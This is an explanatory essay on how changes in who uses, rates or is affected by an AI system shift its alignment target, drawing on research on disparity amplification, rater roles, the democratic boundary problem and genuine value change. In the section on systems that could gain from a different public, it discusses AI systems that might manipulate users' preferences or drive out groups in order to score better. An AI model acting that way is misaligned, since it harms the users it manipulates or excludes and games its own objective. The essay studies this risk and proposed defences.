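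Developers can at least measure a drift that all models share. Chen and colleagues took 18 frequently judged models and estimated the monthly drift for each one from pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting this estimate cut the average rise on the models' own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They add that developers shouldn't always remove such a drift, because users' needs may really have grown.

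### When badly served users leave

A system can also cause turnover in its own user base. If developers retrain it on data from whoever is still using it, the following loop can start:

1. The developer trains the model to minimise its average error over current users, so a small group counts for little.
2. The model serves that group worse than the others.
3. More of the group's members give up on the system, and their preferences disappear from the data.
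4. The developer retrains on the remaining users. The group now counts for even less, and the next model serves it worse still.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this loop and named it disparity amplification. If λ is the expected number of users from group k in round t, R is the group's average loss (how badly the model serves it), ν is the fraction of users who stay at a given loss, and b is the number of newcomers, then

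$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example has two groups of users, one that wants the answer −1 and one that wants +1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the model's answer and the one they want. The model with the lowest average loss gives the mean of what current users want. If the groups are the same size, it answers 0 and both are equally dissatisfied. The researchers show that when a fraction e^(−loss) of users stays each round, any imbalance grows until the model serves only one group.

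The table shows their example, starting with about 3,160 users, 55% of whom want +1. In each round, 1,000 newcomers join from each group.

| Round | Share who want +1 | Model's answer | Stay, of those who want +1 | Stay, of those who want −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.10 | 44% | 30% |
| 10 | 63% | 0.25 | 57% | 21% |
| 20 | 77% | 0.53 | 80% | 10% |
| 30 | 88% | 0.76 | 95% | 4% |

Nobody in this example changes their mind, and the two groups keep arriving in equal numbers. But a developer who looked only at the average would see opinion move steadily towards +1.

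The developer would also see satisfaction improve, because average loss falls from 0.99 to 0.41 over the 30 rounds, even as the shrinking group's loss rises from 1.21 to 3.11. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the general point that overall accuracy can improve during disparity amplification, because the people the model serves worst make up less and less of the average.

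The loop could be avoided if users left more readily. If only a fraction e^(−2 × loss) of them stayed each round, the evenly mixed newcomers would make up most of the pool and bring it back into balance. The loop is strongest when contented users stay for a long time and accumulate. But a group can shrink even if it doesn't start out smaller. In another of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups began with 1,000 users each and the model served them about equally well. Chance fluctuations then favored one group, and after 500 rounds there was almost no data from the other.

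Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea with people, using a system that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions on tweets with different proportions of African-American English and standard American English, and had 1,000 paid participants retype tweets in one dialect or the other. Participants rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers put these answers into the formula above to simulate who would stay. This is weaker evidence than watching users leave, since participants only said what they would do and were assigned a dialect that might not have been their own.

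The proposed remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, gives extra weight to the users with the highest losses. Training ignores losses below a threshold and squares the amount by which others exceed it. The developer needn't know who belongs to which group, only roughly how small the smallest group might be. In the typing test, this raised median satisfaction among minority-dialect users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. But the method can't recover the preferences of people who have already left. It can also treat noisy or malicious data as a neglected minority.

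*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the idea to systems that make repeated decisions about people, and finds a similar self-reinforcing loop when errors drive users away. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) raises a related concern that language models may give worse or less safe answers to groups with too little weight in training. Its method scores each answer relative to the preferences of the group it was meant for, so that the majority's preferences don't set the scale for everyone.

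It is much less certain that the full loop operates in today's assistants. ChatGPT's user base has become more female, older and more international, the opposite of what we would expect if poor service were steadily driving those groups out. But fast recruitment could be hiding some departures, and figures on age and gender would not show the loss of a group defined by its moral or religious views. Hired raters also weaken the loop at its third step. When a group stops using the product, its votes and ratings as users stop too, but a vendor can keep recruiting raters from that group.

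### Systems that could gain from a different public

In Hashimoto and colleagues' loop, each model is fitted to the data it gets, and users leave as a side effect. A system trained to do well over a long period could go further, because its training might reward actions that change the people it later has to satisfy.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes between two changes a content recommendation system could cause. It could change who uses it or change a given user's interests, a distinction similar to that between turnover and conversion. For example, a media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. If a system measures only its audience's response, this self-selection can register as better performance and lead the system to recommend more of the same.

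*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies the distinction to alignment with a whole group. It suggests that an AI system could shift a group's preferences by changing enough individual minds or by influencing demographic change. Since less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, the system could have an incentive to manipulate the group. In the two-group example, when the groups are equal in size, no single answer can bring the average loss below 1, but the loss can fall to zero if one group disappears. A system that maximized the average satisfaction of its current users would therefore score better by losing one group than by serving both as well as possible.

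Klassen and colleagues raise this as a possibility in a position paper but don't report a system that has done it. There is more work on the parallel worry about influencing individuals. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that recommenders trained for long-term results have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. It proposes predicting before deployment how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and penalising changes outside a range considered safe. In simulations, recommenders that stayed within the range avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged. Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that AI systems inevitably help form what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed.

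A safe range needs a baseline, and the 2022 proposal suggests using how users' preferences would have shifted without the system's interference. This is hard to estimate, but it makes sense for a person, who would have kept changing without the system, and for a country, whose people would still have been born, moved and died. It doesn't make sense for a product's user base, because without the product there would be no users. Any rule against an AI system influencing who is counted therefore needs some other account of who should be counted.

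## Whose population an alignment target refers to

A developer has to decide whose values to include before combining them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this standing, and separates it from measurement (finding out what each person values) and aggregation (combining the results). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including the diverse values people actually hold, and any such principle has to specify which people it covers.

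That list also determines how to interpret turnover, because the same shift in the average can be a measurement error if the target represents one population and a real change if it represents another.

### A launch in a new country

Suppose a company offers an assistant in one country, where it has 10 million users. A user asks whether to take a job abroad against their parents' wishes, and raters choose between an answer that puts the family first and one that puts the user's own plans first. In this country, 40% of adults prefer the family-first answer. The company then launches in a second country, where 70% prefer it, and gains 10 million users there. Half of the raters now come from each country. Assume that users and raters are typical of adults in their country, and that nobody changes their mind.

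The share of raters who prefer the family-first answer rises from 40% to 55%, making it the majority choice. Under the standard RLHF formula, that answer's score goes from 0.41 below the other answer's to 0.20 above it. A model trained on the new data will learn to give the opposite advice in both countries. The majority would have flipped once the new country supplied more than a third of the raters.

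To see whether anything real has changed, suppose the home country has 60 million adults, the new country has 20 million, and nobody lives anywhere else. Suppose also that the product affects every adult in a country where it is sold, because parents feel the effects of their children's decisions even if they don't use the product.

| Reference population | Family-first before launch | Family-first after launch | What the rise from 40% to 55% in the data means |
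|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | 40% | 55% | A real change |
| Current users | 40% | 55% | A real change |
| Adults the product affects | 40% | 47.5% | Half real change, half error |
| Citizens of the home country | 40% | 40% | An error |
| All adults alive | 47.5% | 47.5% | One error replacing another |

If the target represents all adults alive, the company's figure was 7.5 points too low before the launch and 7.5 points too high after it. If the target represents the adults the product affects, half of the rise is real and the other half comes from giving the smaller country as much weight as the larger one.

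LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system is only ever aligned relative to particular principals. In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts. On this view, retraining on the new data would bring the assistant into line with most of its current users and out of line with most people in the home country. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems spread, partly because wider deployment brings in people whose values conflict.

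### Hired raters as instruments or constituents

The one argument for using hired raters as the reference population is that the data contain only their judgments. But hardly anyone wants an alignment target to represent raters for their own sake, so whether replacing them matters depends on what they were hired to do.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not the decision is correct.

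A rater who extends the designers' judgment or supplies evidence is a measuring instrument, so replacing one should leave the result unchanged. If the average moves when the vendor changes its staff, the developer should suspect the new pool first, and can check by having old and new raters judge the same answers in the same week. A rater with authority is a constituent. Replacing a constituent changes who has a right to a say, so the result may legitimately change too.

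Whether a rater is faulty depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, the designers can test them against answers they have marked themselves. If the ratings are meant to poll the community, that test would bias the poll by removing people who disagree with the company. A poll can replace any single rater as long as the mix of raters matches the community's. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, draw a related distinction between prescriptive instructions, which fix one meaning for a word such as "harmless", and descriptive ones, which leave the meaning to each rater. Disagreement between raters is noise under prescriptive instructions, but under descriptive ones it provides information about how their views differ.

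Coyne thinks raters have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public, and probably only if the designers also consent. Such a pool would work like a small legislature or a jury. Two juries from the same town can reach different verdicts without either being defective, but both get their authority from the town they represent. Raters who qualify as constituents therefore represent some larger population, which the developer still has to choose.

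The appropriate role depends on why the developer asks people. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes instrumental arguments for letting people decide, which are based on better outcomes, from non-instrumental ones. If better outcomes are the only reason, a panel of experts with better judgment could replace the public. *Who Should Decide* separates the question of who should decide from the question of what the right answer is, using the example of which charity should get Marc's money. An expert on charities may well know the better answer, but the decision is still Marc's because the money is his.

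### What the laboratories have said

AI companies have given quite different accounts of whose views their raters supply. Coyne quotes OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". OpenAI used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when it chose raters. By that standard, new raters who moved the average away from the researchers' view would have counted as worse raters. Google took a similar approach with its LaMDA chatbot. Kirk and colleagues report that its raters followed detailed guidelines, with safety objectives derived from Google's AI Principles.

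Anthropic wrote in 2022 that it let its crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", and it did not select them for agreement with its staff. A change in the crowdworkers would therefore have changed the data, although Anthropic didn't say that the model ought to represent them. It also suggested that a larger set of societal stakeholders could take part in decisions about alignment data. OpenAI later aimed to reflect everyone it serves, which makes a change in its users relevant in a way that it wasn't for InstructGPT.

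Coyne warns against mixing these accounts. If a company announces that the public has authority over its model but drops raters who disagree with its staff, it appears to hand over responsibility while keeping control. A shift in the average would then be hard to interpret, because either the public's views or the company's choice of raters could have caused it.

### Replacing human raters with AI

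AI raters test the distinction well because they could in principle give exactly the same answers as the people they replace. Suppose a model reproduces the home country's preferences perfectly and chooses the family-first answer 40% of the time. If the human raters were instruments, the company has lost nothing and can now measure the same preferences more cheaply. Coyne notes that in initial studies AI feedback did about as well as or better than human feedback on benchmarks.

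If the human raters were constituents, replacing them matters even though the average is still 40%. A perfect forecast of an election can't replace the election, because the decision belongs to the voters. So turnover can change who has a say without moving the average, and a developer who monitors only the average would miss that change.

AI raters often apply a list of written principles, a method called constitutional AI. In Coyne's view, the designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, and the model then interprets a word such as "harmful" using the text it learned from, which is evidence of how other people use the word. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone must still decide who has input on the constitution.

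In a variant called collective constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles, and AI raters apply them. The group's members are the constituents, so the alignment target may change considerably if a new group is convened, but it should stay the same when one AI rater replaces another.

An AI rater might itself be a constituent. Baum lists AIs among the candidates for standing, and Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg's chapter in *The Boundary Problem* examines the conditions for including them in a democratic electorate. If each running copy of a model had a vote, a developer could move the average by running more copies, so AIs with standing would have to be counted some other way.

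### Current users

Users have a much better claim than hired raters. The assistant works for them, they chose it, and the developer can easily ask them what they want. A system that learns its values from the people it deals with gives standing to its users, even if its designers don't describe it that way. On this view, the launch really changed the population's average, which would also change if more women or older people started using ChatGPT.

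Aligning an AI only with its users can harm other people. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. Driving faster saves them time, while driving slower saves energy and is better for almost everyone else. According to a study Baum cites, energy efficiency per mile can vary by 13% depending on how the car is programmed. If only the occupants have standing, nobody else has a say in how the car drives.

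Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more extreme case. It learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to be obscene. Tay's behaviour may have accurately reflected what those users were teaching it, but Microsoft's mistake was to let anyone who talked to Tay decide how it should behave.

### Why a vote can't settle who counts

The company in the example might ask its users whether people in the new country should count. Suppose everyone votes for whichever rule makes their preferred answer win. Before the launch, the home country's users would vote 60 to 40 against counting the newcomers. Afterward, users in both countries would vote 55 to 45 to count them. The result depends on who takes part, even though each vote is fair to those who do.

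Political theorists call the question of who legitimately makes up "the people" the boundary problem. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy can't answer it, because a group has to exist before it can vote. If a second group were appointed to choose the members of the first, someone would still have to choose the second.

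*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the same regress for a vote on AI principles, where it is unclear whether to represent individuals or states. Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A later process can revise the membership, but the initial membership shapes how it does so, so designers can't "let the AI figure it out".

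The economist Joseph Schumpeter was willing to let every people decide who counted as a member. Dahl replied that by this standard Britain was arguably a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Schumpeter's rule would suit an AI company even better, because the company could count whomever it liked and call the result the public's values.

Two political theorists, Gustaf Arrhenius and Sarah Song, think Whelan gave up too early. Both look for an answer in the values that justify democracy rather than in its voting procedures. Arrhenius concludes that everyone affected should have influence, while Song concludes that the citizens of a state should.

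### The people affected

*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) defends the all-affected principle, which holds that the people a decision relevantly affects ought to have some influence over it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) explains that this principle expresses a basic intuition that democracy is good for giving people a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

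Arrhenius imagines the United States choosing between two sites for a nuclear test. Fallout will kill or injure people whichever site is chosen, but the victims will be Americans at one and Mexicans at the other. Americans hold a referendum and choose the site that harms Mexicans. If only citizens count, this decision is not undemocratic.

Conitzer and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They start from a "stakeholder population" of the people a system will affect, and suggest drawing a representative sample of them or letting them elect representatives. Small children and animals might need others to speak for them. LaCroix likewise expects the most consequential misalignment to occur where the people a system affects are not the ones who build, sell or use it. On this view, a change of raters is an error unless it reflects a change in who is affected. New users matter only to the extent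 that the product's effects spread with them. In the example, a parent who has never opened the app counts as much as the child who asks it for advice.

But who is affected depends on what the company decides. The decision to launch in the new country affected people there whom the product had not affected before. The philosopher Robert Goodin takes the principle furthest, to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is virtually everyone in the world. Under Goodin's reading, adults in the new country counted all along, so the right figure was 47.5% both before and after the launch.

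Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds this version as implausible as the standard one and proposes including everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Applied to a company, this would add the new country once the company could launch there and foresee the effects. The population would change before the first new user signed up, and the company would have to consult people who don't yet appear in its data.

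Even the moderate versions are demanding. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin says proposals to give strongly affected foreigners a say in elections still meet "slack-jawed incredulity". Whelan and Dahl objected that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius accepts this but treats the principle as an ideal for judging voting systems. An ideal can be correct even if no state could apply it directly.

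A developer can probably get closer to the ideal than a state can. It could send questions about duties to parents to one pool of raters and questions about farming to another, at little extra cost. Similarly, Coyne's main recommendation is that developers split rating into separate dimensions and design the process for each one according to the role its raters play.

### The citizens of a state

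Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that besides a procedure, democracy needs members who have equal rights, a real opportunity to influence decisions, and enough solidarity to listen to one another. Song thinks states are best placed to secure these conditions and to link representatives clearly to the people they answer to. An electorate of everyone affected by a decision would be too large and would keep changing from one issue to the next.

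If the target represents a state's citizens, a change of raters or users does not by itself change the population it represents. Citizens join by birth or naturalisation and leave mainly by death, under public rules that an AI company doesn't control. Citizenship therefore has a considerable advantage over a user base, which a company can reshape through its marketing.

In the example, the company would end up with two targets, and its assistant would give different advice on each side of the border. This seems acceptable for a question about family duty, but it is much worse where one country's choices harm another, as with the nuclear test. Citizenship can also be a poor way to define the population within a country, because it includes people who moved abroad long ago and excludes foreigners who have lived there for decades.

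Song's argument also depends on what states do for their members. An AI assistant doesn't secure anybody's rights, and its users don't deliberate together. The argument therefore gives clearer support to letting each state's citizens regulate AI than to a company training its model on national polls.

### Humanity, including future people

The widest candidate population includes everyone. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow the "coherent extrapolated volition of humankind", roughly what people would want if they were as intelligent as the AI. He argued that programmers don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. Baum adds that future generations could vastly outnumber the present one, so an AI that gave standing only to people alive now could do future people an extreme injustice.

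If the target represents whoever is alive at the time, only births and deaths change its membership, and the launch is irrelevant. If it also includes all future people, births add no one, because future people already belong to the population. Birth only makes it possible to ask them what they value. Generational replacement then reveals more of the population's values without changing them.

This makes nearly every observed average wrong by an unknown amount. Even the 47.5% in the example comes from a sample of living people. If the two countries' views stayed the same and the new country supplied more than a third of all present and future people, the family-first answer would win. A developer can't check this by asking people who don't exist yet, so it would have to rely on forecasts or on representatives who speak for them.

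LaCroix objects to any target described as the values of humanity. People value conflicting things, so the values they all share are either very few or, like justice and fairness, too abstract to guide a system. This objection is stronger against seeking unanimity than against taking a vote or an average, which doesn't require people to agree.

### Choosing the population before seeing the result

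A company that picks its reference population after seeing the figures can pick the one that gives the answer it wants. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to bias an AI by changing whose values count, from giving standing only to one's allies to killing one's rivals. Killing rivals would bias any AI designed to follow the values of everyone currently alive, unless its designers had guarded against this. Baum argues that society's aggregate values can't provide the standard for telling good changes of membership from bad ones, because those values depend on who the members are.

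A developer can at least name in advance the population for each kind of question and the rule for joining it. If the company in the example had committed to the adults its product affects, it would have given the home country three times the weight of the new one and kept its original advice, by 52.5% to 47.5%. But if it had committed to its current users, it would now have to reverse that advice for everyone.

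## What makes a change of values genuine

Suppose a developer has settled whose values its target represents, and that population's membership really has changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 300 older members died, 300 younger people joined, and support for a practice rose from 46% to 58% without anybody changing their mind. Whether the population's values changed depends on what it means for a population to have values. If they are simply the spread of values among its members, they changed. If a group holds values through commitments or procedures that outlast its members, they may not have changed. If values change only when somebody revises them, they did not change.

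### Values as a summary of the members

List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* defines an "aggregate attitude" as a summary of group members' attitudes to the same question, produced by a rule such as a majority vote or an average. Turnover alone can change it, because the rule uses the current members' views regardless of how they came to hold them. By this test, the rise to 58% is as real as if 120 opponents of the practice had changed sides.

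How much turnover it takes to change a population's values depends on the rule for combining its members' views. In this case, the average moves by 12 points. Under majority rule, the population goes from opposing the practice to supporting it, while under a two-thirds rule it has no view before or after. List cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued that the will of the people does not exist apart from the voting procedure that produces it.

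The aggregate test applies to almost any collection of people. List notes that people can have an aggregate attitude even if they share only a date of birth and don't think of themselves as a group. The test therefore suits the users of an AI system, most of whom will never meet. But it also attributes values to this week's raters, and those values change whenever the vendor hires someone with different opinions. List adds that an aggregate attitude need not play any direct role within the group, and that it is used mainly by whoever works it out. A change in a population's values, in this sense, is only a change in the accurate summary of its members. A developer may need to know about such a change, but it isn't much like a person changing their mind.

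### Values that outlast the members

Some groups can hold a position that differs from the sum of their members' opinions. List, who developed this view with the philosopher Philip Pettit, counts courts, companies and states as agents in their own right because they are organised to form beliefs and goals and act on them. List calls the attitudes of such a group "corporate".

An example adapted from List shows how turnover affects corporate attitudes. A panel of three decides whether an AI assistant should give a certain answer. The members vote separately on whether the answer is accurate and whether it is harmless, and the panel approves the answer if it passes both votes.

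| | Accurate? | Harmless? | Should the assistant give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel approves the answer, although two of its three members would not. If Ben leaves and his replacement thinks the answer is both accurate and harmless, the members go from 2–1 against giving it to 2–1 in favour, but the panel still approves it. If the replacement thinks it is neither, the members are still 2–1 against, but the answer now fails the vote on accuracy and the panel rejects it. Turnover can therefore change either the members' majority or the group's position without changing the other.

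*Joint Commitment* (Gilbert 2015) gives a different account of how people hold a value jointly. People become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to commit with the others and all of them know this. For example, when Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she agrees, they are jointly committed to dancing together. People can likewise commit to valuing something "as a body", which means speaking and acting as a single holder of that value would. Unless they have arranged otherwise, nobody can cancel the commitment alone, and each party has the standing to rebuke another who breaks it.

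Suppose the 1,000 people had jointly committed to opposing the practice, and the 300 newcomers had joined in that commitment. On Gilbert's account, the population could still oppose the practice even though 58% of its members privately support it. Lasagni (2024) similarly argues in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* that organised groups survive changes in their membership and even in their structure. Wray (2024) explains in *Paradigm Shifts and Group Belief Change* that, on Gilbert's account, members of a community can change its core beliefs only by forming a new joint commitment.

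Turnover might still help a group change its values. Gilbert (2016), writing with Weatherall, argues that scientists' obligations to one another can hold back new ideas and changes in their community's beliefs. Outsiders have fewer such obligations, and Gilbert thinks this explains why they play a central role in scientific change. Andersen (2017) disputes that explanation, using the history of a famous mathematical proof. If Gilbert is right, newcomers help change a group's values because they are freer to question them, but the change happens later, when the group commits to different ones.

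De Vecchi (2015), in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, objects that Gilbert treats values like any other belief people might commit to, and so neglects how a value such as solidarity keeps a group together. This is a serious problem after enough turnover, because if every new member recited the commitment and nobody felt it, Gilbert's account would still seem to imply that the group's value was intact.

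The collective test fits some of the populations a developer might choose much better than others. A state has laws and a legislature, so its values might be found there rather than in opinion polls. The users of a chatbot have no commitments to one another and no procedure for deciding anything together, so they have no collective values in this sense that could survive turnover. The nearest thing to such values is a document like Claude's constitution or the Model Spec, which can stay in force when staff leave but expresses the company's position, not the users'.

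### When a person's values change

The person-based test requires that someone has revised their values and that they did so in an acceptable way. These two conditions are easy to confuse because people use the word "genuine" for both.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use it for the first. People's preferences often change because they learn something. Someone who gives up a food after hearing that it causes illness may value health exactly as much as before. An AI system could allow for this by aiming at what the person would want if they were better informed. Genuine value change is harder, because the informed preferences themselves change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list three ways this can happen:

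- **Drift.** The person's values shift without any new information or decision to explain it.
- **Volition.** The person sets out to change, for example by practising an art form in order to appreciate it better.
- **Transformation.** The person becomes someone with different priorities, perhaps by adopting a new way of life.

The new preferences are not more informed or more rational than the old ones in any of these cases, so better information cannot settle which the AI should act on.

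A genuine change in this sense can still be bad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences adapt to their surroundings, including oppressive or addictive ones. Someone with no chance of an education may stop wanting one. An AI that simply served people's current preferences could also manipulate them. To rule this out, a developer would have to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it isn't obvious how to do that.

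Nora Ammann judges whether a change of values is legitimate by how it came about, and sets aside whether the new values are good. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects the music has something to appreciate and spends weeks listening until they hear it. The second joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to convert its members. The first change seems legitimate and the second doesn't, although the resulting taste is the same. According to Ammann, this is because the first person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The third person acquires the taste from videos that a recommendation system keeps suggesting. Ammann finds this case mixed, since nobody forced the person to watch, but the system served the interests of the company behind it and may have encouraged compulsive use.

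Ammann's test doesn't apply to population turnover, because turnover involves no change within a person that the person could have steered.

One could instead treat a person as a series of selves at different times and give each some weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person rather than a collection of moments. This objection is much weaker for a population. A state that keeps its treaties has some of this unity, but the people who happen to use an assistant in successive years are more like a series of separate groups.

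### Progress without anyone's conversion

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell focus more on societies than on individuals, so their criterion is easier to apply to turnover. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they argue that a morally good change is moral progress in the full sense only if it improves people's moral capacities or results, in significant part, from people using them. These capacities include having moral concepts, following moral arguments, caring about consistency and acting from moral motives.

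Buchanan and Powell test the idea on several cases. If a natural change in the environment wiped out many deadly infections, the world would be better, but it would be strange to call that moral progress. In the year 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to all free men in the empire. If this was a ploy to raise taxes and recruit soldiers, it was moral progress only in a weaker sense that allows any human motive. Homicide in Europe has fallen roughly fiftyfold since the fifteenth century. If people at first stopped killing one another only because the state punished them and trade rewarded peace, the early fall wasn't moral progress in the full sense either. But Buchanan and Powell think the decline later became moral progress in the full sense, because many people now accept a moral rule against killing and apply it to strangers as well as their own group.

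The change in the homicide case took more than five centuries, so no individual lived through all of it, and many of the people who accept the wider rule today must have learnt it as children. Buchanan and Powell can therefore count a change as full moral progress even if population turnover caused much of it.

Suppose the practice in the example deserves support. The deaths alone would have raised support from 46% to about 53%, since they removed 210 opponents and only 90 supporters. Nobody exercised any moral capacity to cause that rise, so it resembles the disappearance of the infections. The arrivals raised support by another five points. Whether this second rise counts as genuine change depends on where the newcomers got their views. If campaigners had persuaded the parents' generation to teach the newcomers differently, moral argument contributed to the rise, even though the newcomers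 had no earlier views to revise.

But Buchanan and Powell's criterion tests for progress, and only someone who already knows which moral norms are valid can apply it in full. A developer that is neutral about the practice can still use the part about causes, because it can ask whether moral reasoning produced a shift without first deciding whether the shift was an improvement.

### Change and noise in the kidney study

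A person-based test requires more than asking people the same question twice. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, in which 6% to 20% of repeated answers changed, shows that such changes reveal little about values.

Each session contained 60 choices between two patients, who could differ in eight ways, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain and their past violent crimes. Most of the 1,410 participants failed an attention check or dropped out early, which left 404 to analyse. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed as well as their answers.

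Participants counted as unstable on a measure if they were less stable than the median participant. Of the participants, 147 were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. The gap was 5 points for a small language model trained on everybody's choices together, but that model made more errors for all groups.

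The gap doesn't show that anyone's values had changed, because no model can predict a person who is answering more or less at random. The change in errors over time is better evidence. For the unstable group, a model trained on one session got worse at predicting a person's answers the more questions that person had answered since, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions tested. Random answers alone would make a model inaccurate from the start but wouldn't make it steadily worse. Something about how these people made decisions seems to have changed, though the study lasted only about two weeks and doesn't establish why.

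Many people who gave stable answers came to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have grown tired and stopped weighing everything, in which case an AI should follow their earlier, more careful choices. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons to tell the two explanations apart.

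The second explanation also makes it harder to distinguish revising a value from forming one. Few people have considered how to weigh a patient's drinking against years on a waiting list, so someone who decides in the third session may be forming a first view rather than abandoning an earlier one.

### People who have revised nothing

Someone who has just become an adult is in that position on a much larger scale. Does turnover fail the person-based test, or does the test not apply to it?

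If population turnover doesn't count as genuine value change, the result becomes absurd over a long enough period. Imagine that every opponent of a practice eventually dies, every new adult supports it, and nobody ever changes their mind, so that support reaches 100%. A developer who insisted that no genuine change had occurred would have to say that the population still holds its old values, although none of its members do. An organised group might preserve the old values in its laws or commitments, but an unorganised population has no comparable way to preserve them. It is more sensible to say that accounts of revision explain when a person's values have changed but are incomplete as accounts of populations.

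The gap is smaller for people who join a platform or move to a new country as adults. They have already formed values, and perhaps revised some of them, where the developer couldn't observe it. In principle, Ammann's questions about self-direction apply to those earlier revisions, though not to how a child first comes to value anything.

The values people first form can't be set aside as a special case, either. Panel studies find that adults make few lasting changes on most questions, so much of any population average probably reflects how people grew up. An account that covered only revisions would leave most of those values unexamined, in old people as well as young.

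The account is hard to extend directly to children, because a child has no settled standpoint from which to direct the process. Heng (2024) argues in *Moral change* that people decide whether to endorse a moral view by consulting the values and concerns most central to their lives, and a small child has few of these. If legitimate values had to be self-chosen from the beginning, nobody would have legitimate values.

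A weaker condition could still apply, which is that an upbringing should leave people able to question their values later and free to act on what they conclude. This keeps Ammann's idea that a person should be able to change course, but applies it to their life after learning the values rather than to the moment of learning. It also draws on Buchanan and Powell, since the abilities people need for this are largely the moral capacities on their list.

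### Schooling and indoctrination

Ordinary schooling would fail a strict version of Ammann's test because attendance is usually compulsory, children don't set the curriculum, and a seven-year-old can't stop the process. Schooling can meet the weaker condition if it teaches children to follow arguments and lets them hear from people who disagree.

Two schools might both teach that people shouldn't make animals suffer, but one gives reasons, takes objections seriously and lets pupils argue the other side, while the other punishes doubt and hides the fact that anyone disagrees. If 70% of the pupils at each school grow up to hold the view, both schools move the population's average by the same amount. Education differs from indoctrination in how it changes people's views, so a developer can't tell the two apart from the pupils' answers alone.

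Asking the pupils later whether they approve of their upbringing wouldn't help much either, because successful indoctrination would lead them to say yes. Counting how many change their minds is also unreliable. Adults from both schools might keep their views for life, some because they had considered the alternatives and some because they had never been able to.

The condition shouldn't require a reason for every lesson. Parents tell children not to hit people long before the children can follow an argument for it, so it makes more sense to judge the childhood as a whole. Dependence on other people isn't a fault in itself. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, the influence of others is sometimes part of the value, as in a parent's concern for a child. A child who learns by watching adults can also pick up values that the adults don't hold. List cites survey evidence that in 1968 most white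 Americans greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. A child who learned from such adults what most people thought could have formed a segregationist view that was less common than those adults believed.

The case for extending the test beyond revisions of existing values is clearest when a government takes over the schools. Suppose it leaves adults alone and indoctrinates each new cohort until the population's average values have moved as far as it wanted. On the aggregate test, the population's values have changed. An account that covers only revisions gives no grounds for objecting, because the government didn't tamper with anyone's existing values. Under that account, a government could avoid any charge of manipulating people's values by indoctrinating them before they had formed any.

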